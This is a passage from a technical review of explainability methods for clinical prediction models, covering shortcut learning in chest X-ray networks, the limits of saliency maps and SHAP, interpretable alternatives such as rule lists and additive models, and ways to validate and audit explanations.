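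SHAP has the same limitation when the model stays fixed. If the log-odds rise by 0.05 for each year of age at the training hospital but by only 0.02 at the new one, the model and its SHAP values still reflect the 0.05 increase. Comparing SHAP values between the hospitals can show that the patients' ages differ, but not that age matters less at the new hospital. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) makes this point about an earlier method that compares SHAP values from two sites without using the outcomes at the second.

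Their own method, SGShift, uses those outcomes. It keeps the old model's score and learns a correction from labelled patients at the new site:

new score = old score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₙxₙ

The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the corrections, so most of them become zero. The inputs that keep a nonzero correction are those whose relation to the outcome seems to have changed. In the age example, with enough patients, the correction for age would be close to −0.03 and the others would be near zero.

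Lyu and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 data and found that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. A model trained before Omicron would still give respiratory failure its old weight. Its SHAP explanations would remain faithful to the model and stable from run to run, but they would describe the patients less accurately.

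A few changed inputs are much easier to find than many. Under the assumptions of their proof, the squared error in the corrections is at most proportional to

(number of changed inputs) × log(number of inputs) / (number of patients at the new site)

Going from 40 inputs to 1,600 doubles the logarithm, so the hospital would need about twice as many patients for the same guarantee. Doubling the number of changed inputs would also about double the number of patients needed. If two inputs are strongly correlated, the method may attribute the change to the wrong one. Lyu and colleagues offer a version that limits such false findings by adding artificial copies of the inputs as controls. Because the old model may also have been wrong from the start, another version first fits a correction shared by both sites, so that old errors are not counted as new differences between the hospitals.

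## Can an explanation reveal that a model learned a shortcut?

Scanners, labels and file formats leave traces in a hospital's images. If one hospital has far more cases of a disease than another, a network trained on images from both can predict the disease partly by recognising the hospital. Researchers call these traces shortcuts because they predict the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Tabular records contain shortcuts too, such as the hour of a blood test, but a developer can read the list of inputs. For images, a saliency map seems the obvious way to check whether the network relies on the lungs or on a label in the corner.

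### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand, and text-analysis programs labelled the others from radiologists' reports.

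Pneumonia was labelled as present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

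Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
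| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources has a high AUC of 0.931, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its high score comes from comparing patients across hospitals. In the full data from the two sources, Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80 per cent of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

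The network did at least as well in Indiana as within either of its training hospitals, and the pooled test had exaggerated its ability, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show that it was worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

A second experiment tested the effect of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1 per cent of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The architecture and the number of patients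 were the same, so the change came from the composition of the data. The rise in the pooled score is clearer than the fall in Indiana, where the plausible ranges for the two networks overlap.

The researchers trained a network solely to identify which hospital an image came from, to see how it could do so. It correctly identified 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai. They then divided each image into 49 squares and mapped how strongly each square indicated the NIH. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left or right stood out. But on average, about 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

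These maps explain the network that identifies hospitals, so they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the same features. But they show that almost every part of the image contained information about which hospital it came from. A map for the pneumonia network could highlight only the lungs even if the network recognised the hospital from the way the hospital's software processed the image.

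A model can learn a shortcut even when all its images come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

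### COVID-19, or the source of the image?

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained models on X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to find out what the models had learned.

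Their first dataset imitated the published ones. The COVID-19 images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images came from the NIH. They intended the second dataset to be fairer, so they took its positive images from a Spanish collection of 1,596 X-rays and its negative images from another of 96,270. A single research team had published both collections, and the X-rays came from the same region.

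The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset. On the other dataset, their AUCs fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset they were trained on. They lost about half of their advantage over guessing, even when trained on the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because the two datasets defined the disease differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap did not close when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

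DeGrave and colleagues also tried an older, smaller network and a logistic regression, but neither closed the gap. The regression's inputs were 1,024 features computed by another network, so nobody could have read it like a clinical risk score. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a large one.

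They made their saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which compares an image x with many background images x′:

attribution of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × slope of f for pixel i at a random point between x′ and x

Here the background consisted of COVID-negative images from the training set. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image corners or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

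DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the alterations included features that the classifiers relied on. This result doesn't show which alterations mattered, because the network changed the lungs, markers and borders together.

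Editing the images by hand showed how much individual features affected the prediction. Swapping the left-right markers between an X-ray from a COVID-negative patient and one from a COVID-positive patient raised the negative patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. The positive patient's probability fell only from above 99.9 to 98.7 per cent, so the marker affected the prediction but didn't change the diagnosis. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8 per cent.

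This is good evidence that the networks used shortcuts, because three methods with different weaknesses identified the same features. The saliency maps highlighted candidate features, and the edits tested whether the model relied on them. Counting how often a marker swap changes the diagnosis across thousands of patients would show how much the shortcut matters in practice, which a few striking images cannot show.

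DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognises sex will do better than chance at both. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance reflects signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts of this kind.

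Photographs of skin can contain a similar shortcut. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink, so a network can learn to associate ink with melanoma. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues reported that such markings raised the melanoma scores of a network already approved for sale and made it mistake more harmless moles for cancer.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

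DeGrave and colleagues knew how developers had assembled the data, and they had seen performance fall before they made any maps. A hospital that buys a model may have neither clue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help without those clues.

The researchers planted the shortcuts, so they knew what an explanation should reveal. In one experiment, a network estimated a child's stage of bone development from an X-ray of the hand, and every pre-puberty training image carried a hospital tag. Other networks learned from images with stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into the associated class. It counted as normal if no shortcut moved 10 per cent or more.

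When the image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, but they did so even for networks that ignored the tag. The table compares each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
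| Hand X-rays, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. A developer who sees the tag highlighted on a map therefore can't conclude that the network uses it, which is why DeGrave and colleagues' edits matter more than their maps. The blurred background has no outline for a map to highlight, and none of the methods reliably revealed that shortcut, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

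Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of a shortcut network and a normal network on the same untagged images. They report that the maps don't reveal the hidden tag, but their numbers are less clear. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 for Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. By their guide, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so those three methods produced visibly different maps.

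The difference may still be useless in practice, because a hospital has only one network and no normal version of it to compare. Two normal networks trained from different random seeds might also produce maps this different, and comparing them would show whether the score of 0.35 has anything to do with the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It too compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut. A method can pass such a test if the explanations differ in any consistent way, even one that a person looking at a single network would never notice.

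Adebayo and colleagues therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a saliency map, a list of the most influential training images, or a score for how much the prediction depended on a named concept.

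Without a warning about shortcuts, participants gave the shortcut network a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The list of training images also lowered the rating of the normal network from 4 to 3, so some of this caution was indiscriminate. With a warning, the median for the shortcut network fell to 2 only among participants who saw concept scores. Those scores require someone to name the suspected concept in advance. The study does not show whether radiologists, who know what a normal X-ray looks like, would do better with medical images.

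Developers can also search the data for shortcuts before they explain any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, including the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. These results don't necessarily contradict those of DeGrave and colleagues, who took their negative images from elsewhere, and the networks tested only for particular kinds of shortcut. Developers still have to think of a property before they can test for it.

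### Can a saliency map find the disease?

If a map can't locate a disease that is plainly visible, a doctor has little reason to trust it when it points somewhere unexpected. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists, who outlined ten conditions on chest X-rays. One of their measures was

overlap = area in both outlines / area in either outline

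If a map and a radiologist each mark 100 square centimetres and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is the share of maps whose brightest point lies inside the radiologist's outline.

All seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists on this task. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them. It highlights the regions whose features in a late layer of the network raise the score for a diagnosis. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on small lesions and those with complicated shapes, which may be partly because its maps are coarse. If a map can highlight only whole squares and a nodule fills a quarter of one, the overlap can't exceed 25 per cent.

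A saliency map may overlap poorly with the lesion because it misrepresents a network that correctly used the lesion, or because it faithfully represents a network that used something else. In the second case, the map gives an auditor the information they need. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it shows that saliency maps are poor at locating disease, but not how often they are unfaithful to the model.

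Grad-CAM also located disease better when the network was more confident. A doctor is likely to want the most help with uncertain predictions, where the map is least likely to mark the right place.

*MedicalPatchNet*, a newer design, divides an X-ray into patches and bases its diagnosis on them, so it can map each patch's contribution without a separate explanation method. On the ten conditions in the radiologists' benchmark, its average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. On a wider set of 14 conditions, its average was 0.902, compared with 0.911 for the standard network. The design loses little accuracy on these images, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts. A patch containing a hospital's marker can still raise the predicted risk, and a patch of lung can still contain traces of the scanner.

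### When doctors see a biased prediction

Even an accurate map is useful to a doctor only if it helps them reject a wrong prediction. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six of the patients, participants also saw a model's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

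The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. Compared with the clinicians' accuracy without any model, biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but that is the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation, not the effect of the explanation alone.

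This is the most direct evidence on whether explanations protect individual patients from a biased model, and it is discouraging. However, the participants worked from written cases and could not examine a patient or consult a colleague. Each participant also saw only a few predictions. Someone who looked at a thousand explanations from the same biased model might notice a pattern that isn't visible in three or four.

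There is little later evidence on accuracy. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the map always came last, practice could account for some of it. The study tested whether maps help surgeons more than a useful model's predictions alone, so it does not show whether maps expose a faulty model.

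### One patient or the whole model

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. Their main point is that a bright area over the lung on a heat map shows where the network found something important, but not what it found. It could be the cloudiness of pneumonia or the texture left by a particular scanner. The doctor has to interpret the bright area, and is likely to assume that the network saw what a doctor would have seen. An explanation can then increase confidence in a prediction without giving any reason for it. The three recommend thorough testing on patients from inside and outside the training hospitals, and they oppose making explanations a condition of clinical use.

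DeGrave and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about regulation. They call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical deployment because tests at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. But they used explanations to investigate a model, with many images and follow-up experiments, and Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help with auditing. The two groups disagree mainly about whether explanations should be required.

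On decisions about single patients, the evidence favours Ghassemi. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not protect against biased predictions, and the neurosurgeons gained little from maps. Zech and colleagues' 49 squares support the argument about meaning, since a highlighted lung can contain features that identify the hospital as well as signs of disease. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that Saporta's team concluded from its benchmark that saliency maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

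The COVID-19 study shows that explanations can lead researchers to real shortcuts, and Adebayo and colleagues show how easily the search can fail. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the maps has learned little, because the shortcut may be a blur, or a tag that is absent from the images examined. A suspicious map is more useful if the auditor then changes the feature it highlights and checks whether the prediction changes.

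Explanations are most useful when a shortcut also works on test data from other hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention networks trained to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of the training images show the tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network could pass a test at any hospital whose images include treated patients, and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. A saliency map that highlighted the tube would give a radiologist a reason to test the network again on patients without one.

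## Would a simpler model give a more reliable explanation?

A model that people can read directly needs no separate method to explain it. A saliency map comes from a separate method, so a radiologist who sees a chest tube highlighted on the map still has to test whether the network relies on the tube. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly.

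Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, begins her argument with fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the black box. If the two always matched, a hospital could use the explanation to make its predictions and discard the black box. If they match only 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a doctor can't tell which ones.

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict re-offending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it gave weight to race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it.

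COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistyped 1 per cent of them at random, about 73 per cent of forms would contain an error. Rudin's alternative predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. These three rules make up the whole model, which was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

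The fidelity argument works best against surrogates meant to reproduce a whole model. An explanation can also answer one narrow question correctly. In the bleeding model, stopping the drug lowers the predicted risk by 50 percentage points for the patient with both factors. This is exactly true of the model, but it can't predict the risk for other patients. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" therefore goes too far, although a short explanation of a complex model must leave something out.

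Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains on images, where a short list of rules about pixels would not work. She argues that designers can still make image networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. The patch-based X-ray network supports this because it lost little accuracy, although a doctor still has to guess what it detected in each patch.

Simple parts don't guarantee a readable model either, since people can handle only about seven items at once, by Rudin's estimate. Her rule-list program therefore minimises

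share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best short list is computationally hard. Older programs that add one condition at a time might use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate.

### One curve per input

A generalised additive model is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It replaces each weight with a curve:

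log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curves can be smooth functions called splines, or sums of small trees that each split on one input, as in an explainable boosting machine. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) gives the example of the risk of re-offending, which falls with age and then levels off. A straight line can't follow that pattern, nor can it show that both low and high potassium are dangerous.

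A doctor can explain a prediction by reading the height of each curve at the patient's value. Suppose b is −3.0, and the curves give +0.6 for an age of 80 and +1.1 for a potassium of 5.8. Their sum is −1.3, the log-odds, which corresponds to a risk of 21 per cent. This explanation is exact because the model itself adds these three numbers to make the prediction, so there is no need to make altered copies of the patient's data or choose a neighbourhood. The interventional SHAP value for potassium is the height of its curve minus the curve's average height over the background data.

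The explanation is exact in log-odds, but the effect on the risk depends on the other inputs. The 1.1 that potassium adds to the log-odds raises this patient's risk from 8 to 21 per cent, but it would raise a sicker patient's from 29 to 55 per cent.

An additive model sums the separate effects of its inputs, so on its own it can't represent interactions. If it matched the bleeding model for patients with neither factor and with one factor, it would predict a risk of 37 per cent for patients with both, instead of 65. Developers can add a heat map to represent the interaction between a chosen pair of inputs, but hundreds of them would be unreadable. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by interactions among many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

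### Accuracy on clinical records

Tabular foundation models are the newest alternatives to readable models, and TabPFN was the first to be widely used. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) describes how its second version works. The developers train a transformer on millions of synthetic datasets and then fix its weights. A hospital gives the transformer its own training records along with a new patient's data, and gets a prediction in one pass. Because the prediction depends on both the transformer and all the supplied records, it is even harder to trace than a boosted ensemble's.

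Four sources allow a comparison with logistic regression. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested models on 62,285 cases. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) predicted childhood anaemia in several countries. The other two are *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, which used hospital datasets, and *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

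| Task | Measure | Logistic regression | Tree ensemble | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | AUC | 0.675 | 0.696 (XGBoost) | not tested |
| Childhood anaemia | Brier | 0.212 | 0.207 (XGBoost) | 0.203 |
| One hospital dataset | Brier | 0.134 | 0.134 (CatBoost) | 0.124 |
| Parkinson's disease | AUC | 0.728 | 0.787 (random forest) | 0.822 |
| Parkinson's disease | Brier | 0.221 | 0.194 (random forest) | 0.182 |

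For readmission, XGBoost would order about two more of every hundred pairs of patients correctly. The gap is much larger for Parkinson's disease, but the sample was small and the AUCs varied widely between parts of the data. For anaemia, predicted risks differed from observed frequencies by an average of 4.2 percentage points for TabPFN and 5.2 for logistic regression.

TabPFN does not consistently beat older black boxes. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN's third version scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) but lower on the intensive-care databases MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also found no consistent gain and reported much longer running times.

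A good AUC does not guarantee accurate risk estimates. In the readmission data, 28.4 per cent of the patients XGBoost flagged returned to hospital. The model ranks patients better than chance, so the rate among all patients must be lower, and predicting the average risk for everyone would give a Brier score below 0.203. XGBoost scored 0.217, which is worse, although the paper describes its probabilities as calibrated. SHAP would accurately break down risks that don't match how often patients return. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, scored 0.146, so boosting itself is not the cause.

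*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) notes that clinical studies found TabPFN well calibrated in some settings but less so when the outcome was rare. Readable models can also be poorly calibrated. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) tested three kinds of additive model on 9,255 heart-transplant patients, and all three overestimated the risk. One had a Brier score of 0.083, barely better than the 0.084 it would have scored by giving every patient the average risk.

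The table has no additive models, so it may overstate what a hospital gives up by choosing a readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. Most clinical models predict a yes-or-no outcome, so this ranking may not apply to them. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

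Benchmarks on fixed data also don't measure how much a model can improve when people interpret its results and correct the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger improvements by correcting the data after interpreting its results.

### Why noisy data leave room for a simple model

If many different models are about equally accurate, we would expect only small differences in accuracy between algorithms. The set of these models is called the Rashomon set, and if it is large, it may include simple models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that it does under three conditions.

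- The set of equally accurate complex models is large.
- A small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its measured error.
- Every complex model in the set has a simple model close to it.

The conclusion depends mostly on the last condition, because a simple model that almost copies an accurate one will be accurate too. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As an indirect sign, they suggest checking whether several standard algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting. The readmission models come close to this, with AUCs from 0.675 to 0.696.

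*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why this might happen often in medicine. Noise here means that patients with the same inputs can have different outcomes, through chance or recording errors. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of patients. If noise reverses a fifth of the outcomes, the model is wrong about 26 per cent, and the variance of its error on a single patient rises from 0.09 to 0.19. A flexible model then has more noise to fit, and does worse on new patients than on the training set. Developers notice this during validation and choose a simpler type of model. Among models of that type, a larger share is nearly as good as the best one, which makes an even simpler model easier to find.

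Their experiments support these steps. When they added noise to four datasets, validation favoured shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more inputs.

A "simpler" model may have 100 boosted trees instead of 300, which is still too many for a person to read. The main results from Semenova and colleagues also apply only when error is measured by whether each decision is right or wrong, and they say it is not yet clear how to extend them to other measures. A hospital that needs accurate risk estimates can't assume that the results apply.

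Rudin argues that neural networks dominate work on images and text because these tasks have little noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a complex model can keep improving. Not all medical imaging tasks have so little noise. A fracture can be visible on an X-ray, but whether a patient dies within a year depends on much that the X-ray can't show.

On most of 12 datasets, adding noise made the predictions of equally good decision trees differ more. So although noise can make a readable model possible, it can also leave developers with several that make different predictions for the same patient.

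### What a readable model does not fix

Correlated inputs make a simple model's weights unstable too, as with the two blood-pressure readings.

Additive models allow even more ways to divide credit between features. Semenova and colleagues mention a model that includes age in both years and days. If each had its own graph, a developer could add any curve to the graph for years and subtract the matching curve from the graph for days without changing any prediction. One graph might then show the risk falling after 70 while the other shows it rising steeply. Each graph would show its part of the model exactly, but reading only one would mislead a doctor.

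A readable model also reproduces the patterns in its training records, even misleading ones, as the additive pneumonia model did when it associated asthma with lower risk. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from rules, warns that its rules may reflect bias, measurement artefacts or sampling patterns. A doctor can at least see such a rule and question it if it looks wrong.

### Training a complex model to be easier to explain

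Developers can also keep the black box but train it to suit the explainer. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call their version ExpO. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = prediction loss + γ × average squared error of a linear surrogate near each training case

For each case, the program fits a linear surrogate to the network, much as LIME does, and measures the gap between the surrogate's output and the network's. Training then adjusts the network to reduce both the prediction error and this gap. A larger γ puts more weight on making the network easy to explain.

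On seven regression datasets, the penalty often cut the surrogate's error by more than half, while the model's prediction error stayed about the same or fell slightly. Plumb and colleagues also predicted deaths in hospital among 9,104 patients. With the penalty, LIME's average error near a patient fell from 0.182 to 0.051, and the model's accuracy went from 83.0 to 83.4 per cent. Standard penalties on large weights did not make networks easier to explain, which fits the view that a function's shape matters more than the size of its parameters.

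People also found the explanations more useful. Online participants changed the features of a house one at a time to raise its predicted price to a target, using the explanations as a guide. The 54 whose results counted needed an average of 8.00 changes with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. This tests whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, which better fidelity should improve, but not whether a doctor would make better decisions.

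The penalty can make the model less accurate if developers set it too high. On a breast-cancer dataset, a stronger penalty made the network much easier to explain but reduced its accuracy from 99 to 92 per cent. The penalty could also remove a real interaction. The best linear version of the bleeding model gives a patient with both factors a risk of 55 per cent instead of 65, so the penalty would make the explanation accurate by making the prediction worse. It also doesn't address retraining or errors in the records.

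*XNNTab* (2025) builds the explanation into the network, using a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Across seven datasets, its average F1 score was 0.81, the same as an ordinary network's, compared with 0.83 for XGBoost and 0.58 for logistic regression. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three of the datasets and fell far behind on the others, so how much performance a very simple model loses depends heavily on the task. XNNTab's explanations may be less reliable than its accuracy suggests. If its features depend on the random seed, as they did in the language model, two equally accurate XNNTab networks could explain a patient's risk in different terms.

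## How should an explanation be validated before clinical use?

An explanation can fail in several ways, and a test for one usually misses the others. Readable models need many of the same tests.

| Failure | Test | What the test cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation does not match the model | Change inputs and rerun the model, group by group | A model that is wrong about the patients |
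| The explanation hardly depends on what the model learned | Retrain on shuffled labels | An explanation that depends on the model but is still inaccurate |
| The explanation misses effects in the data | Plant an effect with a known answer | Trouble with real effects that are more complicated than the planted one |
| The explanation depends on the luck of training | Retrain on resampled patients and with new seeds | An error that all the records share |
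| The pattern holds only where the data came from | Repeat the analysis in an outside population | An error that both populations share |

### Fidelity, one group at a time

A fidelity test is easy to run because it needs patients' inputs but not their outcomes. For LIME, analysts can count how often the surrogate's decision agrees with the model's. SHAP always passes that check, so analysts have to change an input, rerun the model and see whether the prediction changes as a reader of the explanation would expect.

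Overall fidelity can hide a gap between groups, so analysts need a separate figure for each group. Small groups make this difficult. The 95 per cent interval around a measured rate of agreement extends in each direction by about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the rate and n is the number of patients. With 2,000 test patients and 85 per cent agreement, the interval is 1.6 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 100 with the same agreement, it is 7 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be 78 or 92 per cent. If agreement in this subgroup were really five points lower than among the other 1,900 patients, a standard test would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time.

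Narrowing the subgroup's interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 1,225 patients from that subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 5 per cent of the hospital's patients, a random sample would need about 24,500 people to include that many. Analysts can avoid this by sampling the subgroup directly, and they can include recent patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

Testing many groups can produce false positives. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level. Analysts should therefore choose the groups in advance and check any surprising gap on new patients.

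### What an outside auditor can check

A hospital that can run the model can test any explanation directly, but an outside auditor, such as a patients' organisation, may have only the decisions and explanations that a company has already issued. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases such an auditor would need.

A local explanation can be treated as a region around one patient and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. For example, the rule might be that the model recommends admission for patients like this one when potassium is above 5.5. In this setting, an auditor receives a random sample of patients, with the model's decision and an explanation for each, but cannot submit new cases, so checking one patient's rule requires other patients in the sample who fall in the same region.

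Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that the smallest region covers. If every region covers one patient in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 puts about two patients in each region, which is too few to check a rule. Getting about 100 patients into each region would take a sample of 100,000. They also prove that, in the worst case, pooling the results from many sparsely filled regions is still not enough.

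The regions shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a region limits each input to a range that contains half of the patients, and the inputs are independent. With 10 inputs the region covers about one patient in 1,000, and with 20 inputs about one in a million.
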